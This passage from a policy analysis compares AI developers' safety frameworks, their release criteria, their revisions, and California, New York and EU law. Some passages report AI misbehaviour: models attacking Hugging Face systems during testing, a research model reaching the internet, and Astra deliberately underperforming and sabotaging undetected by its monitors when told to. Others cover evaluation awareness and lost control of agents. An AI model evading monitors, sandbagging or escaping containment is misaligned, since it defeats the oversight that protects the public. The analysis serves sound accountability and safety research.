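Whether OpenAI complied depends on how "specified" is interpreted. Its actions can be read as compliant, because by September it had written new security requirements and let only work that met them continue. The timing supports this reading, since the halt applies to Critical models and OpenAI did not formally classify Astra as Critical until four days after it had restarted the large run. The case against this reading is that OpenAI already strongly suspected Astra was Critical on 7 August, and kept training on a smaller scale while it was still writing the requirements.

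Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because version 2 has pages of safeguards and security controls for High but none for Critical. OpenAI had sixteen months to write the Critical standard, and the threat of a halt should have encouraged it to do so early, much as Anthropic's rule encouraged staff to build classifiers early. Instead, OpenAI defined its requirements when the model was nearly finished, which is when the temptation to make them achievable is greatest. The halt was also easy to end, because it lasts only until OpenAI decides that it has "specified" the safeguards.

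The pauses were expensive by OpenAI's account, but it is hard to credit all of them to the framework. The two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, which might have led even a company with no thresholds to pause. The threshold's clearest effect was the 7 August decision to stop Astra work that did not meet the stricter requirements.

OpenAI based the release itself on its judgment that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which it supported with several comparisons. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face incident, testers gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol attempted such an attack in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none.

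These are large improvements, but an improvement is not a pass. Version 2 requires an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, and *Path to Astra* gives the 91.5 percent without one. Readers cannot tell whether 85 percent would have stopped the launch. The figure also means that 8.5 percent of the requests got through. If an attacker had the same chance on every attempt and the attempts were independent, ten tries would succeed at least once with probability

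1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 0.59.

OpenAI also uses filters and account monitoring, which should catch many of the harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI should therefore have set a limit in advance on how often an attack could get past all the layers together.

Astra's clean record in the simulation is also limited evidence. Even 100 independent tests without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 percent. A model that recognised the simulation might also behave better in it than elsewhere. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to stress that observing no failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should take evaluation awareness into account.

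However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without getting caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. Monitoring that reasoning was one of the safeguards that justified the release. OpenAI argued that the weaker safeguard mattered less because Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. That may be right, but it requires weighing evidence about how Astra behaves against evidence about how well it can be monitored, and version 2 doesn't specify how the advisory group should do this.

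OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a finding that weakened its own case. It might have had less reason to look for one under the 2023 rules, which mainly required a low score. It is also not clear that those rules would have blocked Astra. The model might have rated "medium" with its safeguards on, and the 2023 framework already included restricting a model to trusted users as a possible way to lower its risk.

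### Moving the checks into training

Much of the danger in these events arose before any release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so a release criterion could not have prevented it. In the autumn, OpenAI began setting conditions for earlier stages.

On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" for this documentation. It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody planned for.

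Training safety cases extend pre-commitment to a decision that most frameworks barely cover. But OpenAI has committed only to producing an argument, which could be weak. An aircraft company, by contrast, has to meet an agreed list of objectives and satisfy a regulator. Until OpenAI decides what would make a training safety case fail, the documents will do more to help reviewers question a training run than to make anyone stop it.

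OpenAI published the guidelines during another pause. It had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described its new arrangements on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They divide a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before release. During research, the main protection is containment. When staff start using the model, they test its alignment and monitor it closely. OpenAI adds protections against large-scale misuse at release.

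Some of the new controls are precise. The Japanese news report 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says that training now runs without an internet connection and that jobs stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This limit resembles a functional safety requirement, because anyone with access can time it. The reviews between stages depend far more on who conducts them and what the reviewers are allowed to overlook.

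OpenAI has started to let outsiders see more of that process. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announced that four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside OpenAI to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This arrangement goes further than version 2, which promised outside testing only where OpenAI thought a release warranted it, and partly revives the independent audits of 2023. The assessors can make it harder to hide weak evidence, but leadership still decides on releases.

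The rewritten Preparedness Framework had not appeared by early December 2026. In a separate governance document published for legal purposes in May, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Version 2, from April 2025, therefore appears to remain in force alongside the newer guidelines, and nobody outside the company can be sure which prevails if they conflict. If a model reached Critical in biology or AI research, version 2 would again require a halt until OpenAI had specified the right safeguards, which it would again have to do with the model already built.

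## What do other developers commit to?

Google, Meta and xAI also publish safety frameworks, and all three rewrote theirs between April and June 2026. Google leaves most of the decision to judgment but has added a lower tier of thresholds. Meta made its thresholds easier to cross and softened the consequences of crossing them. In 2025 xAI set numerical pass lines for deployment, which few developers have done, but its current framework has none.

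### Google's critical and tracked levels

Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) covers the models of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Its capability thresholds, called "critical capability levels", mark the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. Google also sets an earlier alert threshold to catch a model that might reach the critical level before the next assessment.

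Under version 3.0 of Google's framework, a model that reaches no critical level is acceptable to release. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, the risk is acceptable "if, for example," Google judges that safeguards have reduced the danger to an appropriate level and that the weights are secure enough. Because these conditions are only examples, Google could accept the risk for a reason it had not listed and still follow the framework.

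The listed conditions are flexible too. In judging the safeguards, Google may consider how widely it will release the model, how often people have misused similar ones, and whether a competitor already offers an equally capable model with few protections. Google recommends a security level for the weights, but can accept a lower one if competitors protect similar models no better, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights exceed the risks. It acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

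Version 3.0 was less specific than version 2.0 in several places, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. For instance, version 2.0 had a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates", which gives an outside reviewer no figure to check, unlike Anthropic's factor of two.

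Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, drops "for example", so the conditions for release now read as requirements. Google can still choose among the same alternatives within them. The main addition is a set of "tracked capability levels", for risks that are significant but not severe. There are two:

- A model reaches the weapons level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack causing "significant but not severe harm". Google does not attach a number of deaths or a cost to either adjective.
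- A model reaches the stealth level if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

In 2025 Google called its misalignment thresholds exploratory and had no acceptance criteria for them. It must now periodically assess the risk from a model at the stealth level, including when its own staff use the model for sensitive work such as automating AI research. The phrase "cannot rule out" also puts the burden of proof on Google. However, Google may release such a model without reducing the risk further if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. A model can distort tests of those tendencies more easily than other tests, by recognising that it is being tested. Google also requires a safety case only at critical levels, not at tracked ones.

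Version 3.1 now lets Google move the alert threshold after a model sets off an alert, if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. There is good reason to allow this, since an alert that comes too early is a poor warning. But the staff who move the threshold will already know which result set off the alert, and Google does not promise to publish the old threshold or the new one.

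It is also unclear who would approve a release. Version 2.0 named three internal councils. Version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", and the one-paragraph description of governance that Google added in 2026 names no person or committee. This unnamed body can also let Google skip the capability assessment before small private releases.

### Meta's thresholds and consequences

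Meta published its first framework in February 2025. The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is from April 2026, and its change log lists the new consequences.

| Risk before safeguards | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

Under the new rules, Meta may release a "high" or "critical" model once it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. It may keep developing a "critical" model on a similar condition. The 2025 framework's wording made stopping the default, and anyone who wanted to continue had to argue for an exception. Its "do not release" rule was probably never permanent, though, since the framework also referred to reducing risk to moderate levels.

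Meta also changed what puts a model in the upper categories. In 2025 the model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which Meta defines as being an essential controlling factor in the outcome. Now it generally has to "substantially contribute" to one, which means being a material factor. A model that was one of several tools that could help an attacker might not have met the old standard but would probably meet the new one.

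The consequences are therefore looser, but they apply to more models. Whether Meta's framework is weaker overall depends on how much evidence Meta requires before it judges a safeguard sufficient. If a risk cannot be mitigated, the new rule should block release as firmly as the old one did. But staff with a finished model may persuade themselves that a safeguard works.

Meta limits that freedom with a fixed rule for cyberattack risk, one of the clearest in any framework. Testers give the model simple hacking challenges and count a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the model solves fewer than 75 percent in every category, Meta rates its cyber risk as moderate or lower. If it reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk as "high" and will not deploy the model until it has passed harder tests. A model would fail these if, for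 example, it broke into a realistic company network from start to finish without triggering any alarms.

Meta has fixed the number of attempts as well as the threshold, which prevents the confusion between single-attempt and ten-attempt scores described earlier. The threshold is also fairly cautious. If a model's chance of success is the same on every challenge and its attempts are independent, it needs only a 13 percent chance per attempt to reach 75 percent in ten attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). By default, Meta withholds a model that reaches the threshold while testing continues.

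Meta is less strict about biological weapons. As an "illustrative example", it would accept a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80 percent of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40 percent of the time under typical attacks. Meta may raise these thresholds for more dangerous models, and it also considers other evidence.

Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to that officer, make the final decision. They also assign the model's risk rating and confirm changes to the framework. Meta keeps some tests secret from the teams that train its models, which makes the tests harder to game. But it has no equivalent of the functional safety assessor, who must be independent of the project.

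### xAI's pass lines

xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised an update within three months. In July it released its model Grok 4 without the usual safety report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites this as a failure to follow a published commitment. It adds that the draft contained capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and that xAI left them out of the final version in August. xAI could reply that the draft applied only to models it had not yet started developing. Even so, removing a threshold a month after releasing a model that exceeds it looks bad, and xAI's framework offered no explanation.

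The August framework from xAI (2025) did contain two new numerical conditions for deployment:

- For biological and chemical weapons, the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on a test that xAI had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.
- For loss of control, its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a published test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers when a prompt pressures it to lie.

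These are acceptance criteria in the strict sense, because anyone who sees the scores can tell whether the model passed. They differ a lot in quality.

The weapons threshold is fairly demanding. Someone who needed answers to 30 restricted questions and asked each once would get one or two. Persistent users would get more by rewording their questions, and xAI did not specify how hard its testers had to try. Outsiders also can't repeat the test, because xAI keeps it private.

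Anyone can repeat the MASK test, but xAI's threshold was very lenient. A model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". That slightly overstates the point, since a model that readily lies is harder to supervise. But a model that lies under pressure from a prompt may only be following the prompt. A low MASK score would not rule out the more worrying case of a model that deceives its developers for reasons of its own.

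xAI said it planned to add thresholds based on other tests. Instead, the two it had are gone. xAI (2025) issued another framework on 31 December, and the company became part of SpaceX in February 2026. In the version that took effect on 30 June, xAI (2026) refers to thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins but gives no numbers for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The final decision also reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Nothing in the text connects this change to the merger, and much of the new wording follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

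Meanwhile, xAI has come to see cyberattacks as a more serious danger. In August 2025 it reported that its models were still worse at them than a human professional, and it relied on training the models to refuse. By June 2026 it thought frontier models could meaningfully help attackers find targets, develop exploits and plan operations. The August framework named four tests for weapons and hacking, including Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, but by June xAI had stopped naming the tests it uses.

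Meta still uses the MASK test. Its example of an acceptance criterion for models that can do certain long or covert tasks is a score of at least 40 percent. If that score is the share of answers that are not lies, a model that lies 60 percent of the time would meet Meta's criterion, but xAI's old threshold would have blocked it. Meta may revise the figure and treats the result as one input to a "holistic assessment".

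### How the frameworks scored

The research organisation SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* in December 2025. It compares twelve frameworks using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each framework receives one of seven scores, from 0 to 100 percent, on each criterion. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

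The table shows the overall scores and the scores for two criteria that bear directly on release decisions. To score well on go/no-go decisions, a framework has to explain when a model may proceed, who decides and on what basis. The last column shows the scores for committing to pause development if safeguards are inadequate.

| Developer | Overall | Go/no-go decisions | Putting development on hold |
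|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 75% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 75% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 75% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 75% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 75% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% | 25% |
| Magic | 11% | 50% | 25% |
| Naver | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% |

The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding; the researchers took them from industries with decades of practice. But developers could improve a great deal by borrowing from one another. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median of 18.

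The go/no-go column measures how well a company describes its procedure, not how tightly the procedure binds it. xAI got 10 percent with a framework that had two numerical conditions for deployment, while OpenAI got 75 percent with one that leaves the decision to leadership's judgment. The researchers also gave xAI zero for measurable limits on how often safeguards may fail, and wrote that no developer specified any. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 seems to contradict this. They may have thought one private test covered too little of the risk, but a reader who saw only the zero would not know the limit existed.

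The go/no-go criterion also counts for only about 1.6 percent of the total score, because it makes up a quarter of the decision-making score, which makes up a quarter of the governance score, which makes up a quarter of the total. If xAI had matched OpenAI on this criterion, its total score would have risen by one percentage point.

Rankings depend heavily on what the graders count. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI judged only the companies' written frameworks, while AI Lab Watch looks at more than those. SaferAI ranked G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, third, and disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework.

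A high score is evidence that a company has made specific commitments in writing. Outsiders can quote those commitments back to it, as critics did when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. But a score cannot show whether a threshold is in the right place, because a framework gets credit for defining a threshold even if that threshold is far too high. A score also doesn't show that the commitments will last. Anthropic ranked first with version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. Meta scored 75 percent for go/no-go decisions with a framework that included the terms "stop" and "do not release", which it has since removed.

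The researchers acknowledge that their method may underrate a company with careful practices but sparse documents, and overrate one that makes detailed promises but ignores them. They point out that outsiders cannot tell these companies apart without independent audits. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit, and only G42 and Anthropic firmly committed to having outsiders check about once a year whether they follow their frameworks.

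## What does the law require of criteria and revisions?

In 2024 a developer's safety framework was a voluntary commitment, but since January 2026 a large developer that ignores its own framework may also violate California law. Legislators have mostly let companies write their own criteria, and have regulated whether the companies publish them, follow them and explain changes to them.

The main texts are the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the safety chapter of the EU Code.

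| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | A voluntary way to meet binding duties | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Who sets the criteria | The developer, but they must be measurable | The developer | The developer |
| If the risk is unacceptable | The developer may not proceed | Whatever the developer's framework provides | Whatever the developer's framework provides |
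| Changes to the framework | A changelog with reasons, and the full text to regulators within five business days | If material, publication with a justification within 30 days | The same as in California |

### Europe requires a line but does not draw it

The EU's AI Act is binding and places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models on the European market. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from August 2025 and let the European Commission fine companies from August 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code, which the Commission released on 10 July 2025, as a "voluntary tool" for complying. A company that doesn't sign the Code has to meet the Act's requirements some other way.

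The European Commission says the safety chapter concerns only a small number of companies, and the chapter's drafters assumed 5 to 15. But the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the drafters warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years.

A company that signs must divide each risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its current model has not reached. It must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and outline the safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. A company that has made this forecast has less excuse for waiting until the model is nearly finished to write the safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra.

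The company must then apply a safety margin. The Code does not set its size, but the margin has to allow for weak elicitation, improvements after the test, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and attackers getting around safeguards. In the earlier biology test example, the limit was 50 correct answers out of 100. If past tests had understated models' scores by up to eight points, and later training usually added five, the company could lower the limit to 37. The model that scored 41 would then have failed, and the company could not have released it without biology filters.

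Under the Code's strictest rule, a company may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. This rule is close to the general promise that Anthropic removed from its policy in 2026. However, the company decides what is acceptable, so a lenient criterion makes the duty lenient too. The requirement for measurable tiers limits this freedom less than it might seem, since xAI's June 2026 framework follows the Code's wording but contains no numerical limits.

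Companies that sign must review their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if an incident or a new ability casts doubt on them. The review must list any occasions when the company did not follow its framework and explain why. Each new version needs a changelog that explains what changed and why. Within five business days of confirming a new version, the company must give the unredacted text to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

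A company must have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. It is less clear whether this deadline also applies to later changes. If it doesn't, a company could see a model's results, loosen a criterion, release the model the next day and inform the AI Office the following week.

The Code also requires a report to the AI Office before release. In it, the company must justify accepting the risks and describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification "would no longer hold". Even a panel that relies on holistic judgment can write down what would change its mind, and officials can later compare that list with what happened.

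### California enforces the company's own text

SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident involving certain kinds of model behaviour. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively internally.

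The California Legislature made companies liable for failing to follow whatever they publish, but it did not say how safe a model has to be. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. In the earlier example, a three-month delay cost a company $300 million in sales, so the penalty alone would not have made it wait. Bad publicity and the prospect of a court case may deter companies more.

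Companies also may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether they follow their frameworks, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Employees who assess these risks can report violations to the Attorney General, and companies may not punish them for it. These reports could be important because outsiders rarely see the evidence that would show whether a company met its own criteria.

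SB 53 gives a company 30 days after making a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new text and a justification. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, points out that the law does not define "material modification". The law also sets no standard for the justification, so it might be enough for a company to say that its competitors have weaker rules. Because the justification may follow the change, a company could rewrite a criterion on the 1st, release a model on the 2nd and publish its justification on the 31st. SB 53 does not specify which version of the framework binds the company in the meantime.

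New York at first went further. The version of the RAISE Act that its governor signed in December 2025 prohibited releases that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required a yearly independent audit. Under that prohibition, a court could have found a release unreasonable even if the company had fully followed its own framework. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that a March 2026 amendment removed both provisions and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Later violations can carry a penalty of up to $3 million.

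The final RAISE Act largely copies SB 53, but it requires companies to describe their practices "in detail" and lets a new state office write further rules on what they report. The act was not yet in force in early December 2026, but EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that the Attorney General had set up an enforcement team and that developers could already register.

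Laws of this kind make precise criteria riskier for the companies that publish them. Suppose one company promises not to release a model if attackers get past its filters more than once in 1,000 attempts, and another promises only that its safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Both then release models whose filters fail once in 500 attempts. The Attorney General can prove the first company's violation by comparing the actual failure rate with the promised limit. To prove a violation by the second, the state would need to persuade a court that the company's judgment was poor enough to break its promise. A cautious lawyer would advise the first company to adopt the second company's wording, and the law would allow the change.

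There is little evidence yet that companies have followed such advice. xAI dropped its numerical limits during SB 53's first six months, but nothing in its new framework connects the change to the law. Meta published its 75 percent rule for hacking challenges in April 2026, after the law took effect, so at least one company is still willing to be precise.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI faced the first prominent accusation under SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said in the system card that this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached this level.

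The Midas Project, a watchdog group, replied that at that level the framework also required safeguards against a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The company said it had meant to require these safeguards only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and had clarified this in the system card. It also said that its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in the model.

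Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests.

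Even if OpenAI read the clause correctly, it treated two uncertainties in opposite ways. It applied the safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity although it could not show that the model had reached that level. It could not measure autonomy definitively either, but it accepted indirect evidence that the model fell short and did not apply the safeguards tied to autonomy. If it had been equally cautious about both, it would have applied all the safeguards, however it read the clause.

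The dispute also exposes a gap in the law. A company must publish a justification when it materially changes its framework, but not when it "clarifies" the framework. OpenAI may well have intended the narrower meaning from the start. But it put the clarification in the same document that announced the model, so the public did not learn how OpenAI read its rule until the model was out.

California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same kind of safeguard, this time for large-scale internal use. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of a company, which may choose and change its own plan but may not violate it or lie about it.

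### OpenAI's separate legal document

On 28 May 2026, less than four months after the dispute began, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI says this is its framework under SB 53, and the document also serves as the public summary of the one the company maintains under the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it and, according to OpenAI, includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

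This division could make some of OpenAI's promises harder to enforce. The new document describes a top tier for cyberattacks that is similar to Critical, but leaves out the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development at that level. It bars deployment if residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", which it does not quantify. OpenAI again decides by holistic judgment whether a model has reached a threshold, and the document does not disclose the warning scores for its tests. It also omits the misalignment safeguards at issue in February.

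If courts treat only the new document as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the company could break the promise to halt without paying a penalty for failing to follow its framework. But courts may not separate the new document from the Preparedness Framework, because the new document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a release and describes the two as jointly setting out OpenAI's practices. The ban on misleading statements also covers anything a company tells the public about catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy.

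OpenAI has legitimate reasons for a separate document. SB 53 covers much smaller catastrophes than the Preparedness Framework does, and the laws apply only above certain amounts of training compute. OpenAI also wants to experiment with stricter practices, and it might stop publishing these experiments if each one created a legal duty. There is no public evidence that it wrote the separate document to escape the February complaint.

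The legal document covers more in some respects. It includes harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. As the Code requires, OpenAI must also record, for each model it accepts, the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for doing so may fail. But the document gives no tiers for manipulation and calls the company's approach "exploratory". European officials may see more detail in the unredacted framework.

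OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the document and decides which are necessary. Two boards or their committees receive material updates "for oversight", and the company publishes its reasons within 30 days, the maximum SB 53 allows. Lawyers are better placed to judge whether new wording complies with the law than whether it still protects people from the danger the old wording addressed.

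### California sues on other grounds

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, but not directly for breaking a published criterion. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. In the opening paragraphs, the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but does not identify those policies or mention either of OpenAI's frameworks.

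A violation of SB 53 could still be part of the case, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. But Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) mentions no such violation in its summary of the claims, which concern inadequate monitoring, ignored warnings and misleading assurances. For example, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

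The older laws suit the state's aims better in one way, because they allow the court orders California wants to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. SB 53 provides only for a financial penalty when a company breaks its framework. But the Unfair Competition Law's penalties are much smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the state would have to prove 400 violations by one defendant to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53.

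A claim based on the *Frontier Governance Framework* would also be limited by what that document covers, which is only models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", internal risks from models that get around oversight. OpenAI could argue that it does not cover experimental agents in a hacking test. The state does not need to win that argument if it can show that OpenAI endangered the public or misled people about how carefully it ran its tests. A company that avoids precise criteria may therefore be harder to sue under SB 53, but its vaguer safety assurances can still be used against it.

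## How can justified revisions be told from rationalizations?

California requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework but does not define what makes a justification good. Outsiders cannot see the motives behind a change, and the people who made it may not see them clearly either, since people can rationalize a decision afterward without being dishonest. But outsiders can often examine the circumstances of the change.

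### Five checks

People cannot revise a rule to suit a result they do not yet know, so it matters whether the revision came before the result it affects. A revision just before a launch is suspicious because staff usually know the results by then, but the timing can be a coincidence. If a company with four well-spaced major launches a year revised its policy on random days, about 9 percent of the revisions would fall in the eight days before a launch. Revisions also cluster before launches because people notice the flaws in a rule when they have to apply it. Developers test models throughout training, so staff may have a good idea of the final score months before the official test, and a revision that predates the test could still be a rationalization.

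Delaying a release costs a developer money, so its staff will be easily persuaded that a rule is too strict. Loosening a rule therefore needs a stronger justification than tightening one. Tightening can also be a distraction, if a company announces a demanding test for a danger its models do not pose while relaxing the test for a danger they do pose.

A good reason for changing a criterion should hold whether the model passed or failed. If a benchmark no longer separates strong models from weak ones, for example, that is true regardless of the result. A claim that survey respondents misunderstood the question is a weaker reason if nobody would have checked for misunderstandings after a reassuring answer. Anthropic's follow-up to its February 2026 survey had this flaw, because Anthropic queried only the worrying answers. Even a reason that passes this check may not be the real one, since a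 company can decide to change the rule first and then look for a sound argument.

It also matters who approved the change and what they stood to gain. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, which would rule out an executive with shares. Such an executive may be right, and may understand the model better than any outsider, but someone with no stake in the launch should also have to agree to the change.

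Finally, a developer can score a model under both the old and new criteria and report both results, so readers can see whether the change affected the outcome. This places little burden on an honest company, as long as it can still run the old test. Anthropic posts marked-up copies of many policy revisions, and its archive of former roadmap goals keeps their original wording. These records let readers compare the texts, but readers also need the score under the old criterion.

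### The checks applied to eight revisions

| Revision | Before the result? | Direction | Reason holds either way? | Approved by | Old criterion kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: a case for safety replaces named tests | For later models, yes, but after it had missed some requirements | Both | Mostly | Its board | Text only |
| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion no longer tracked | Unclear | Looser | Yes | OpenAI | Text only |
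| Anthropic, May 2025: security standard excludes more insiders | Unclear; eight days before a launch | Looser | Yes | Its board | Text only |
| xAI, August 2025: cyberattack thresholds removed | No | Looser | No reason given | xAI | No |
| OpenAI, February 2026: safeguards required only with long-range autonomy | No, unless OpenAI always meant this | Disputed | Yes | OpenAI | Original wording stands |
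| Anthropic, February 2026: general promise to pause dropped | Yes | Looser | Mostly | Its board | Text only |
| Anthropic, April 2026: "doubling" refers to AI progress | No | Rules out a stricter reading | Yes | Its board | Both readings published |
| Meta, April 2026: "stop" becomes "develop with mitigations" | Unclear | Both | Unclear | Meta | Text only |

xAI's change does worst. A rationalization would look much like this, although xAI could still reply that the draft thresholds never applied to Grok 4.

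Anthropic's April 2026 clarification also came after a relevant result, but it has a strong defence. Anthropic said its research threshold could be read as doubling either the rate of AI progress or researchers' productivity, and that it meant the rate of progress. If it had meant productivity, the median answer in its own February survey, a gain of 100 percent, would have met the threshold. But the old wording referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which fits Anthropic's reading better.

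The May 2025 change is harder to judge. The reason for it would have been equally good months earlier, which counts in its favour but doesn't explain why Anthropic acted eight days before a launch. Anthropic's internal security assessment from that month might settle the question by showing whether the company already met the older standard. If it did, the change made no difference to the launch.

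A single revision can also contain changes that deserve different verdicts. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it also dropped its threshold for models that could replace an entry-level researcher. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had determined that its latest model was below that threshold but had published a report on the model's sabotage risk as a precaution. The old policy required this kind of safety argument once a model crossed the threshold, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer commits to one. Dropping the threshold therefore didn't spare Anthropic the work for the model it had just tested, but it removed the obligation for later models.

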